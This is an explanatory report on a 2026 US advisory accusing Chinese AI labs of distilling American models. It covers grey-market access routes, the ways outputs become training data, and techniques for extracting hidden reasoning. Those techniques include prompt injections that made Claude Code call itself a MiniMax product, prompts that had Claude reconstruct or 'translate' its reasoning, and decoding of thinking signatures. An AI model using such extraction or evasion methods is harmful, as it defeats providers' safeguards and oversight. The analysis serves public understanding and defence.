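- OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models from its API in January 2024, about a year and a half before the alleged campaign. The agencies may mean GPT-3.5, which stayed available for longer.
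- Gemini 2.5 Flash Image makes and edits pictures, which would help little with the software engineering and mathematics that Moonshot was allegedly seeking. Computer vision is a more likely use. Anthropic listed it in February among the abilities that Moonshot had tried to extract from Claude, along with tool use and the operation of a computer.
- gpt-oss-20b is an open-weight model.

The last of these, gpt-oss-20b, matters most because its inclusion suggests that the agencies didn't check whether each use broke a rule before listing the American models they believed Moonshot had used. OpenAI published the model's parameters in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use a work, modify it and build on it commercially. Moonshot could download the model and run it on its own computers without an account or a proxy. Training on its outputs would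 break no API terms, and even the Frontier Model Forum counts such distillation as authorised. Nor is it a frontier model, since it has about 21 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of K3's size, and will run on a good laptop.

Apart from Fable 5, everything on Moonshot's list was available by early autumn 2025, and DeepSeek's list stops at Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The agencies mention none of the Claude, GPT or Gemini models that came out over the following winter, although Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026 and two more models by July. The agencies may have had a detailed source on both companies that dated from about autumn 2025, and added the Fable 5 allegation later. If so, the accusation about K3 rests on different evidence from the rest of the list, and errors in the older entries are little help in judging whether it is true. Shen (2026) reported in July, in *AI experts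 blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, that researchers saw no evidence for the claim and that some credited K3's own technical innovations.

### Alibaba and MiniMax

Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud computing group, is by far the largest of the six companies and develops the Qwen family of models, many of them open-weight. The agencies allege that in late 2025 it distilled Claude and GPT-5 to improve its models' programming, customer service dialogue and "image/character creation". The last item is puzzling because Claude produces text and code, not pictures. It may refer to written descriptions of characters or prompts for an image generator.

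Alibaba's list is hard to check because the model names are vague. "Claude Opus" and "Claude Sonnet" each cover several generations. Anthropic sold its Claude 4 generation as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, so the three Claude entries could refer to just two models. Those two models and GPT-5 were all available by August 2025, and the agencies don't specify a version of Qwen, so the allegation is consistent with the release dates. Its vagueness would also make it difficult to disprove.

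Anthropic has made a more precise accusation against Alibaba, about a later period. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports a letter of 10 June 2026 in which Anthropic described a campaign from 22 April to 5 June of that year, the largest it had seen, with more than 28.8 million exchanges. The agencies' account of Alibaba covers only late 2025. Both accounts can be true, since Alibaba could have distilled Claude in the autumn and again in the spring, but the letter doesn't corroborate the charge about late 2025. It is strange that the agencies, writing in September, left the larger and more recent campaign out of their section on Alibaba. They may have limited that section to what they could support from their own information, or Anthropic's findings may have reached them too late.

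MiniMax is a Shanghai company that makes general-purpose and programming models. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*. The agencies allege that MiniMax distilled Claude and Gemini models in late 2025 to improve M2, a model for programming and agentic work.

MiniMax released M2 on 27 October 2025. Google didn't release Gemini 3 Pro, one of the models on MiniMax's list, until 18 November, so MiniMax can't have used it to train the original M2. The agencies may be using "M2" to include M2.1, an update MiniMax released in late December. That was five weeks after Gemini 3 Pro and still within "late 2025". "Gemini 1" is harder to explain. Google released its first Gemini models in December 2023 and had retired them by late 2025, and they were far weaker than Gemini 2.5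 Pro.

Another entry, Claude Code, is Anthropic's programming tool rather than a model. In it, Claude reads a developer's files, writes code and runs commands. The agencies allege that MiniMax used it to generate, analyse and refine code for its internal software. That is ordinary use of a programming assistant, though it may have broken Anthropic's rules about who can be a customer. It is distillation only if MiniMax trained a model on the results.

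The agencies also allege that MiniMax used prompt injections to trick Claude Code "into believing it was a MiniMax product". A prompt injection is text placed in a model's input to override its existing instructions. Claude Code normally runs with instructions from Anthropic that tell the model what it is, and MiniMax allegedly tried to override them.

The agencies don't explain this, but a plausible reason is to keep Claude's name out of the training data. A student model trained on thousands of conversations in which the assistant calls itself Claude may later tell its own users that it is Claude, which would embarrass the developer and point to where the data came from. If Claude calls itself a MiniMax product instead, the developer has less to remove from the data. The reason could also be more innocent. Companies that build a product on someone else's model routinely instruct it to use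 the product's name, and MiniMax staff could have been testing how Claude behaved under their own product's instructions. That would still be a strange thing to do inside a competitor's programming tool, and the agencies don't quote the prompts, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

### StepFun and Z.AI

StepFun is a Shanghai start-up that former Microsoft researchers founded in 2023. The agencies say it distilled nine Claude and GPT models between late 2025 and early 2026 to improve the coding and agentic functions of Step 4. SecureWorld adds that StepFun allegedly accessed the models through pools of employee accounts.

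StepFun's list is more consistent than those for DeepSeek and MiniMax. Every entry has a version number that matches a real product. The oldest, Claude Opus 4.1, came out in August 2025 and the newest, GPT-5.2, in December, so all nine were available in the alleged period. Step 4 is also numbered after Step 3.5 Flash, which StepFun released in February 2026. Consistent dates don't prove the charge, since anyone could compile such a list from public announcements. But the agencies evidently could get these details right, which makes the confusion in DeepSeek's list harder to attribute to general carelessness about model names.

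Z.AI, the last of the six, is a Beijing company that develops the GLM models. It began at Tsinghua University and used to be called Zhipu AI. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.AI released it on 16 June 2026. CAISI put the model's overall ability at about the level of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Yicai Global reported in February that Z.AI had appealed for help with a shortage of computing resources. Such a shortage gives a developer more reason than most to look for training methods that use less computing power, but it isn't evidence that Z.AI distilled anyone's model.

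The agencies allege that by mid-2026 Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. According to SecureWorld, the purpose was to develop chain-of-thought reasoning. Both American models date from 2026, so this allegation is among the most recent in the advisory, along with the one about Fable 5. GLM-5.2 is the obvious candidate for the model that benefited, but "by mid-2026" is vague enough that the data could equally have gone into a successor.

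CyberInsider repeats the figure of billions of tokens. At Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, which is high even among American models, a billion would cost $50,000, and a company of Z.AI's size could easily afford several billion. If the figure is accurate, it suggests a deliberate programme, but it doesn't show that distillation was the "critical core" of how Z.AI builds its models.

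### The companies' replies

None of the six companies immediately answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026). When Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February, TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of them had responded in public or to journalists. Alibaba did not immediately reply to Reuters about Anthropic's letter in June, and The Edge Singapore reported that the company had no comment. The denials have come from the Chinese government, including a flat rejection by its Ministry of Commerce in July.

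Their silence is weak evidence of anything. A company that had distilled Claude would have reason to say nothing, but so would one that hadn't, if it expected a lawsuit or sanctions and its lawyers had told it to keep quiet. A blanket denial would be risky for almost any AI developer, because text written by other companies' models is all over the web and some of it ends up in everyone's training data.

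The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report, from December 2024, says that DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on about 1.5 million examples. According to the report, an internal version of R1 generated the reasoning examples, while DeepSeek's previous model, V2.5, wrote the answers for creative writing, role-play and simple questions, which human annotators then checked. These are some of the abilities that the agencies say DeepSeek took from American models. The agencies cite the report for its cost figure but don't address its description of the data.

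DeepSeek's researchers described R1's training in a peer-reviewed paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025 with the referees' comments and the replies to them. They reported training R1-Zero from V3's base model by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct final answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming and providing no worked solutions to imitate. R1-Zero developed long chains of thought without a teacher model. R1 came from a longer process that began with several thousand example chains of thought and alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

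In the exchange with the referees, the researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning generated by OpenAI's models. They said the base model's training text came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that they had not deliberately added synthetic data. But they acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models, so the base model could have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told *Nature*'s news team that the rebuttal was as convincing as could be expected in any publication. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other labs' attempts to reproduce the method suggested the method was good enough to work without OpenAI's data.

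DeepSeek is an interested party too, and the referees couldn't inspect its training data. Its denial covers only OpenAI, so it doesn't rule out the use of Claude or Gemini, and the word "deliberately" means it doesn't exclude training on a lot of machine-written text from the web. The denial also concerns only R1 and its base model, as they stood in January 2025. The agencies' list fits those models worst, because only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps one other entry existed in time. The list fits V3.1 and V3.2 much better, but the R1 paper doesn't describe how DeepSeek trained them.

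## How does the advisory say the companies got access to US models?

A Chinese lab that wants to train on Claude's answers has two reasons to hide. First, Anthropic, citing national security, does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. OpenAI and Google also leave mainland China off their lists of supported countries. Second, the US providers' terms of use forbid customers to use the answers to develop competing models. China's internet filters also block ChatGPT and many other foreign services.

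The regional rule is easier to enforce than the rule about training. A provider can ask new customers who they are and check which country a request comes from. It can't see what customers do with the answers on their own computers, so it has to infer training from the pattern of requests. A Chinese lab can lose its account for being Chinese, whether or not it was distilling anything. A student in Shanghai who wants help with a programming assignment can lose an account for the same reason, and both may turn to the same sellers to get around the ban. Proof that someone in China disguised their location is therefore only weak evidence of distillation.

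### Four routes to the same model

The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that the companies sent requests through the providers' own ("native") APIs, and through cloud companies, third-party aggregators and a grey market of proxies known as transfer stations. The routes differ mainly in whose account sends the final request to the model, and so in what the model's developer can see.

| Route | Whose account reaches the model | What the developer can typically see |
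|---|---|---|
| Native API | One that the lab opened, allegedly under false details | Registration, payment, network address, prompts |
| Cloud company | The lab's account with the cloud company | Often very little, since the cloud company keeps the customer records |
| Aggregator | The aggregator's own | The aggregator and the prompts, but not necessarily who wrote them |
| Transfer station | One of many that the station controls | What looks like an ordinary customer outside China, and the prompts |

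Labs are most exposed through their native APIs. According to SecureWorld, the agencies describe clusters of accounts that have similar registration and payment details and often switch between models. The Next Web adds that single accounts sent requests from many network addresses. Fraudsters also look for weak points in the sign-up process. In February, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said were the most common routes for setting up fraudulent accounts.

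Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude. Their customers sign up with and pay the cloud company, so Anthropic may never learn who they are. Amazon has long told users of Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models, that the models' developers can't see their prompts. This privacy appeals to banks and hospitals, but it also makes distillation harder to detect for Anthropic, which has the most reason to look for it. A lab whose accounts Anthropic has closed could still buy access through a cloud company, where large bills for AI use are common.

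An aggregator gives its customers one account and one bill for models from many developers. OpenRouter is a well-known American example. Ordinary software companies use aggregators to compare models or to keep working when one provider has an outage. The agencies object that aggregators "automatically obfuscate user metadata to avoid detection". Metadata here means the information sent with a request besides its text, such as the sender's network address, the software used and a user identifier. The wording leaves unclear who is trying to avoid detection. An aggregator may withhold its customers' details only to protect their privacy or to stop a model developer from poaching them, but this would still help a distiller avoid detection.

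*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes transfer stations as similar to OpenRouter, but with the purpose of hiding where queries come from. In outline, the lab's program sends a prompt to the station's server, which forwards it from an address outside China using one of the accounts the station controls. The American provider sees what looks like an ordinary foreign customer, answers the prompt and charges that account. The station then passes the answer back to the lab, and can keep a copy. The lab pays only the station and has no dealings with the provider. In September Anthropic said the labs it accuses generally reach Claude this way.

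A lab can also get answers without sending any requests. Anthropic alleges that labs buy saved transcripts from resellers, including the operators of transfer stations, who often record customers' conversations without telling them. Closing accounts can't undo this because the exchanges have already happened. Anthropic also accuses some labs of quietly forwarding their own users' requests to Claude and keeping the answers. Those prompts come from real people with unrelated problems, so they should look much more like normal traffic than thousands of variations on one scripted question would.

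### The transfer-station market

Most public knowledge of the market comes from Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, who investigated it for ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reports that the stations operate openly on the code-sharing site GitHub, the shopping site Taobao and the messaging service Telegram.

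Qian lists professors, students, tech workers, independent developers and hobbyists among the users. Uren adds resellers, who buy access wholesale and repackage it for individuals. Demand from programmers is especially strong. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, academics and engineers at several Chinese tech companies said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code and were eager to try each new version. Some of these engineers may work for companies that make competing models, but they could want a better programming assistant without planning to distil it.

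Anthropic has come across the reseller market while investigating other matters. It traced a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, to an account that was a reseller's relay. More than a dozen unrelated customers were using the account, and together they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. In another case, a Chinese app studio used resellers to run thousands of fake dating profiles. Because many customers share a reseller's account, the provider cannot judge the account by one user's behaviour, and any distillation requests are mixed with unrelated ones.

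The stations rely on a chain of suppliers. Uren, summarising Qian's findings, describes firms that register or acquire accounts in bulk, others that supply foreign phone numbers, and others that let customers pay through Chinese payment systems. Qian argues in ChinaTalk that each control the providers introduced, from blocking by location to phone verification, credit card requirements and live biometric checks, led to a matching method of evasion. When a provider began to ask for identity documents, intermediaries supplied fake ones. Where fakes fail, Uren reports, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to complete the check in person.

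That last method defeats the purpose of an identity check without forgery. A real person with a valid document did open the account, but the check can't establish who will use it later. Stricter checks make each account more expensive, which should matter to a business that needs thousands, but the prices suggest that providers have not yet made accounts scarce.

#### Why access is so cheap

Chinese users pay 70% to 90% less than the official price for Claude, according to Uren. It seems odd that a middleman with all these suppliers to pay could undercut the company that makes the product. There are several explanations, and not all of them involve theft:

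- Stations collect the free credit that providers give to new accounts. A business that registers accounts by the thousand can collect a lot of it.
- They divide one subscription among several customers.
- They sell their customers' conversations as well as selling access.
- Some cheat, charging for a frontier model while sending requests to a cheaper or open-weight one.
- Some don't pay for the access they sell. Anthropic says that proxy services use stolen credit cards and API keys, the secret codes that identify a paying customer's software.

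Splitting subscriptions could account for the whole discount. Suppose a plan costs $200 a month and its limits allow use that would cost $2,000 through the API. The provider can afford this because most subscribers come nowhere near the limits. A station that shares the plan among enough people to keep it at its limit pays $200 for $2,000 worth of tokens, a 90% discount.

Stolen keys cause a different problem for providers because the requests come through a real customer's account, with a normal history and a valid payment method. The customer may not notice until the bill arrives. In a hacking case unrelated to distillation, Anthropic found that an intruder had used one company's stolen key for about three weeks.

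The sale of conversations is this market's most direct link to distillation. Uren treats it as an established part of the business and calls the logs a "happy by-product". Qian is more careful in ChinaTalk, writing that logs "may have become a commodity" with uses from model training to targeted fraud. Anthropic supports Uren's account, but it has an interest in the matter and hasn't published any sales records. Stations have a clear incentive to sell logs, since every prompt and answer already passes through them and storage costs almost nothing. How many of these logs end up in training data is unknown.

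If a grey-market seller substitutes a cheaper model for Claude, a student loses a little money, but a lab would train its new model on the wrong model's answers. The agencies say that the companies check the quality of the answers they collect, and present these checks as a way to detect American countermeasures. Any lab that bought from transfer stations would need similar checks to detect dishonest sellers. A large company might also prefer to run its own accounts, at least for its most valuable data. The grey market's disguise would be more useful to a company of Moonshot's size than its discount, because even a billion tokens at Fable 5's official price would be a small expense for it.

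Uren expects US efforts to disrupt the market to have a limited effect, because it is profitable and distillation is only an offshoot of it. He thinks the export controls on Fable 5 probably prevented distillation, but only by keeping everyone else from using the model too. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls, and three days later Uren was betting that grey-market sellers were already working to supply Fable 5. After access reopened, Moonshot had about two weeks to collect Fable 5 data before it released Kimi K3. Collecting data that quickly is more feasible when a market already has accounts in place, though this doesn't show that Moonshot did so.

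### What the agencies found in MITRE ATLAS

Much of what the agencies describe already had a name in ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS as a companion to ATT&CK, its older and better-known list of the ways hackers break into computer networks. ATLAS groups techniques by what an attacker is trying to do at each stage, such as acquiring resources, gaining access to a model or taking data out. Shared names let a security team at Google compare what it sees with a report from OpenAI, even if the companies would otherwise describe the same behaviour differently.

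SecureWorld lists several of the matches. The agencies class transfer stations as infrastructure that the attacker acquires in advance, and fraudulent accounts as access to a model's inference API, the channel through which a finished model answers requests. They class prompts that get a model to reveal its hidden reasoning as a jailbreak. They also say queries on a single topic ran from thousands into millions, "far exceeding legitimate use".

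The agencies also say that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which they take as evidence that the company was monitoring the provider and had infrastructure ready. Anthropic had reported the same switch in February, saying that nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved. The speed is weaker evidence of sophistication than it sounds, because AI companies announce new models publicly and a customer who already has access can usually switch by changing the model's name in its software. Many legitimate developers do so on the day of a release. But moving nearly half of a very large operation at once does suggest that someone was directing it centrally.

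SecureWorld interprets the use of ATLAS as a sign that the government wants people to see distillation as adversary activity rather than a business dispute. Using this catalogue does have that effect, because every entry in it describes an attack. But customers open accounts, query APIs and change models every day, and listing these steps in ATLAS doesn't make them hostile. The agencies' case depends on the false identities, the evasion of regional bans and the purpose of the requests.

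### The four tactics the agencies call new

The agencies' announcement, reprinted by Manufacturing Business Technology, also lists four practices that ATLAS doesn't cover: the misuse of premium subscriptions, a central system for routing requests, software that removes identifying metadata, and the systematic management of quotas and costs. The agencies allege that the companies used these practices to keep an unauthorised operation going. None would look very new to a software engineer. Many companies that use several AI models have a central gateway that distributes requests, keeps costs down and switches provider during an outage, and some remove personal details from requests to protect privacy. ATLAS may leave these practices out because they are ways of running a large operation rather than ways of attacking a model.

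#### Pooled subscriptions

The agencies allege that the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams of developers to save money. SecureWorld reports that the agencies single out StepFun, which allegedly pooled employee accounts and balanced the load between them. Load balancing means sending each new session to an account with spare capacity, so that no account hits its limit while others go unused.

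A per-account limit is meant to cap how much one customer can take, but a customer can get round it by using a pool of accounts. Anthropic's figures for the peak of Alibaba's alleged campaign, nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, average at most about 860 a day per account, or one every 100 seconds. That would be a lot for a person typing questions, but a programming agent can make hundreds of requests in one job, so many of those accounts could have passed for busy developers if judged separately.

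One would also expect pooled subscriptions at a company whose programmers just wanted to use Claude at work, as MiniMax's allegedly did, and couldn't buy it legally. StepFun's pools would break Anthropic's regional rule either way, but they don't prove distillation.

#### Central routing and automatic switching

With central routing, the lab's researchers send every request to one internal service, which decides which model, account and route to use. SecureWorld says the alleged systems give the companies unified control across models and providers. Kratsios had already made a similar allegation about Moonshot's internal platform.

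Such a system makes blocking much less useful. A researcher who loses an ordinary account has to stop work until someone arranges another. With a router, a request that fails on one route is sent again on the next, and the researcher may not notice. The agencies call this "automated failover between pathways during blocking attempts". To interrupt the work, the provider has to find and close every route at about the same time, but it controls only some of them. It can't close accounts with a rival provider, and it may not know that the accounts it has just closed were linked to others still active at a cloud company.

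Anthropic has described two cases that fit this description. In the Alibaba campaign, it identified a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, whose operators hid behind residential proxies, which relay traffic through household internet connections so it appears to come from ordinary homes. When Anthropic banned the pool, Alibaba "quickly shifted" to a second one. Earlier, after Anthropic banned accounts belonging to the three labs it accused in February, replacements appeared within hours, according to Just Security. Neither case shows that software made the switch automatically. A few employees with a list of spare accounts could also do it in hours, so confirming the agencies' claim of automation would require evidence from inside the companies or very precise timing data.

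#### Removing the metadata

The agencies allege that the companies' infrastructure automatically strips identifying metadata from requests before they reach the provider. If this works, the provider can't use that metadata to link a request to the company behind it or to other requests from the same source.

These details have been very useful to investigators. In February Anthropic said that it had used request metadata to trace accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and had matched metadata from Moonshot's campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. Evidently those labs had not removed everything. A lab that did would be harder to identify, so the campaigns that providers have publicly attributed may be the more careless ones. Automatic removal is designed to prevent such slips, because it doesn't depend on each employee remembering to remove the details.

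Sharing accounts makes attribution even harder. Anthropic found that some of the accounts it connected to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company that develops AI models. Without reliable metadata, a provider that identified one Alibaba request in such an account could easily blame Alibaba for all the others. But removing metadata doesn't hide the full prompt, when each request came or which account paid, so the provider can still look for the same unusual prompts in otherwise unrelated accounts.

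#### Cost optimisation

SecureWorld describes the last practice as treating access as a routing and pricing problem. The same model can cost different amounts through the API, a cloud company, a shared subscription or a transfer station, and each route has its own quota. The alleged systems use the cheapest suitable route until its quota runs out, then switch to another.

Always filling the cheapest quota first is meant to save money, but it also spreads the traffic. Many accounts end up with heavy but permitted use, and the campaign moves between routes as prices change. A security team watching one platform would see requests start and stop for no apparent reason, even if no one at the lab had planned this as a disguise.

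It is also unclear whether the companies used several providers mainly to avoid detection. The agencies say that the companies "deliberately distribute operations" to avoid detection at any single point, but they also say that the companies wanted the best capabilities of each American model. The second aim alone would lead a lab to use Claude, GPT and Gemini. In either case, each provider sees only the requests to its own models. If a lab splits its requests equally among three providers, each will underestimate the campaign by two-thirds. If one provider bans every account it finds, the lab can still use the other two.

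## How are a model's answers and reasoning turned into training data?

Once a lab has access to Claude or GPT, it has to decide what to ask and then turn the raw replies into data its training software can use. Anthropic is the main source on how the accused companies allegedly do this, but it could see their requests far better than the training that followed.

### From a target ability to a training set

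The Frontier Model Forum lists four common targets: mathematical and scientific reasoning, programming with software tools, interpreting images and diagrams, and general problem-solving. Distillers choose targets based on what they want their own models to do. Programming and mathematics are also attractive because a computer can check many of the answers. Legal work, which the NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek also wanted, is much harder to check automatically.

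Distillation sometimes targets behavior that the teacher model isn't especially good at. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write politically safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders, probably to teach its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. Claude has no special expertise in Chinese censorship, so DeepSeek would have been using it mainly to produce text quickly and cheaply.

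The distiller next produces prompts in bulk. One way is to write a template and have a program fill in the blanks. Combining 40 kinds of bug, 25 kinds of application and 10 software libraries gives 10,000 different programming tasks. Anthropic gives the example of a request for rigorous data analysis, which looks harmless on its own but becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Public data can also supply tasks. Anthropic says that Z.AI's researchers used public databases of software vulnerabilities to make capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver typically breaks into a deliberately weak program to find a hidden string of text.

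Filtering the answers takes more work than collecting them, because a student model will also imitate its teacher's mistakes. For code, the distiller can run every solution against a set of tests and discard any that fail. It can also request several solutions to a hard task and keep one that passes. But a program may pass by accident, or because the teacher wrote it to satisfy those particular tests.

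A second model can look for such problems. In Z.AI's alleged capture-the-flag campaign, another US lab's model solved the challenges and Claude Opus 4.6 mainly graded the solutions. Z.AI also allegedly used Claude to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges to Z.AI over ten days in June 2026 and says that most of them were used for this cleanup. A campaign can therefore involve many more exchanges than it produces training examples.

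A useful training set can be small. Radar Digital's *China expands use of US AI models for training* (2026) summarises a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents. In one experiment from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 examples from OpenAI's o1 and used GPT-4o mini to help turn them into 10,750 training items in Chinese and English for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns it detected had collected.

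### A worked example

Suppose the teacher has to repair a small function that should return the median, or middle value, of a list of numbers but fails on some lists. The teacher works as an agent, running commands and reading the results. The record of the job below, including its token counts, is invented.

| Step | Content | Written by | Tokens | Used as a training target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
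| 1 | Request to repair the function | Distiller | 40 | No |
| 2 | Reasoning: find out which lists fail before changing anything | Teacher | 60 | Yes |
| 3 | Command to run the tests | Teacher | 15 | Yes |
| 4 | Result: for 1, 2, 3, 4 the function gave 3 and should have given 2.5 | Test software | 120 | No |
| 5 | Reasoning: the list is in order, so sorting isn't the problem; four numbers have no single middle one, so average the second and third | Teacher | 180 | Yes |
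| 6 | Change to the code | Teacher | 70 | Yes |
| 7 | Command to run the tests again | Teacher | 15 | Yes |
| 8 | Result: all tests pass | Test software | 30 | No |
| 9 | Short explanation for the user | Teacher | 50 | Yes |

The whole record becomes one training item of 580 tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, the student reads all of them, but the loss normally counts only the 390 that the teacher wrote:

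$$L = -\sum_{t} m_t \ln q(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

As before, $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $q$ is the student's probability for it. The new factor $m_t$ is 1 for the teacher's tokens and 0 for all other tokens. Without it, the student would also learn to predict the output of the test software, which it will never have to write.

Training in step 5 makes the student more likely to produce this line of reasoning after this error message. The student learns little beyond medians from one record. But thousands of records of different bugs share a routine (run the tests, read the error, find the cause, change the code, test again), and the student can learn to apply it to bugs that aren't in any of the records.

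Imitation gives the student little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which differ from the teacher's. Reinforcement learning provides that practice. In a method that DeepSeek used for R1, the student attempts a task several times, and training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. For example, if two of eight attempts to repair a program pass the tests, and a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the average reward is 0.25. The two successes are 0.75 above it and the six failures are 0.25 below. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the student learns nothing from that group.

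This is a good reason to do the fine-tuning first. A student that solves such tasks 1% of the time has only about an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. If training on the teacher's records raises its success rate to 20%, that chance rises to 83%, and the student can learn from most groups of attempts. A modest amount of distilled data can therefore make a much larger amount of reinforcement learning productive. The fine-tuning isn't always necessary. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero learned to reason without it, though that model started from a strong base model.

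The teacher can help in this stage too, by writing practice tasks or grading the student's attempts. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, or list of criteria. The Frontier Model Forum describes another method that needs only the teacher's ordinary answers, not its grades. A separate program learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and training rewards the student for answers the program can't distinguish from the teacher's.

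### Why the reasoning matters so much

In the invented record, 240 of the teacher's 390 tokens are reasoning. If the provider hides them, the student sees an error message followed immediately by the correct code change. It can still learn that fix, but it has to infer the reason for it, and other bugs will need different fixes. According to SecureWorld, the agencies similarly argue that a student learns a method as well as facts from chain-of-thought data.

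In Anthropic's tests, reported by 许 (2026) in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems. With summaries of the reasoning, the score was 71.8%. The gap is large, but the student trained on summaries still solved most of the problems. The comparison doesn't show how much either student gained from Claude in total.

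OpenAI found a gap in the same direction. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes the company's test on programming and defensive security tasks, in which student models trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on high-level summaries. The gap remained after a light round of reinforcement learning. Both companies have an interest in results that justify hiding their models' reasoning, but the finding is unsurprising, since a worked solution contains detail that a summary omits.

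Protecting this commercial advantage is one reason to hide the reasoning, and the providers also cite safety. Anthropic says that a model distilled from a frontier model can help someone achieve dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning ability carries over without the teacher's safeguards. If this is right, refusing questions about pathogens isn't enough to prevent the danger, since ordinary mathematics and programming answers would also help train such a model.

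O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning, arguing that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them because an agent's chain of thought is often the first sign that it has stopped following instructions. Someone who sees only a summary may notice too late to prevent a destructive action.

### How distillers try to recover it

The simplest way to get a model's reasoning is to ask for it. SecureWorld reports that the agencies single out DeepSeek for prompting models to describe their internal reasoning step by step, despite the providers' restrictions on revealing it. Anthropic gave a slightly different and more precise description in February, saying that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out.

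Asking a model to explain an answer it has already given wouldn't necessarily recover its hidden reasoning. The model can write a plausible explanation without repeating what it wrote the first time, and will probably leave out the false starts. For a function that computes a median, it might go straight to averaging the two middle numbers and never mention checking whether the list was in order. Such an explanation is still useful training data because it gives a student model steps to imitate from problem to answer, but it is worse for teaching the student model to notice and correct its own errors. Requests for these explanations are also hard to forbid, since a teacher who asks Claude to explain a solution to a class wants much the same thing.

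Alibaba allegedly added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write its reasoning between markers in the visible answer before giving the result. Software could then extract the marked text and convert it into fine-tuning data. The Frontier Model Forum describes two less direct methods. A distiller can ask the model to criticise and improve a supplied chain of thought, or to grade an answer and explain the grade in full. The feedback then contains the model's own reasoning about the problem.

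As providers got better at refusing such requests, at least one lab began to search for weaknesses systematically. Anthropic describes a test in which a lab it doesn't name sent over twelve thousand requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning. Claude or its safeguards rejected the vast majority, but the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

The lab could find techniques that work even if the rejection rate is high. If only one in a thousand had worked, it would have found twelve, and it could have used each on any number of prompts until Anthropic noticed. However, such a test also gives the provider thousands of examples of what to look for.

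Other techniques extract reasoning that the model has already written. One lab had Claude "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages. Another technique used the way the API handles long tasks. An agent often needs its earlier reasoning after it runs a command, so Claude's API gives the customer a "thinking signature", Anthropic's term for a reference to the hidden text. The customer's software sends the signature back with the next request, and Anthropic's servers look up the reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these signatures and got Claude to turn them back into readable text in new sessions.

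OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation against the company's models that it first observed in early July 2026. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the model until it reproduced reasoning that OpenAI had meant to keep hidden. They didn't break OpenAI's encryption or access a database of stored conversations. The manipulation could work because the model has to be able to read its earlier reasoning in order to use it, and can therefore sometimes repeat it.

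Both companies have since restricted how customers can reuse or edit the context around hidden reasoning. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives an early estimate that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data. OpenAI could test only the attacks it had thought of, and a lab that has tried twelve thousand techniques will probably try more.

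### Other people's conversations

Prompts written from a template tend to be tidy and similar, whereas real users give incomplete instructions, change their minds and paste in broken code. This makes conversations with real users valuable as training data, which helps explain the trade in saved transcripts.

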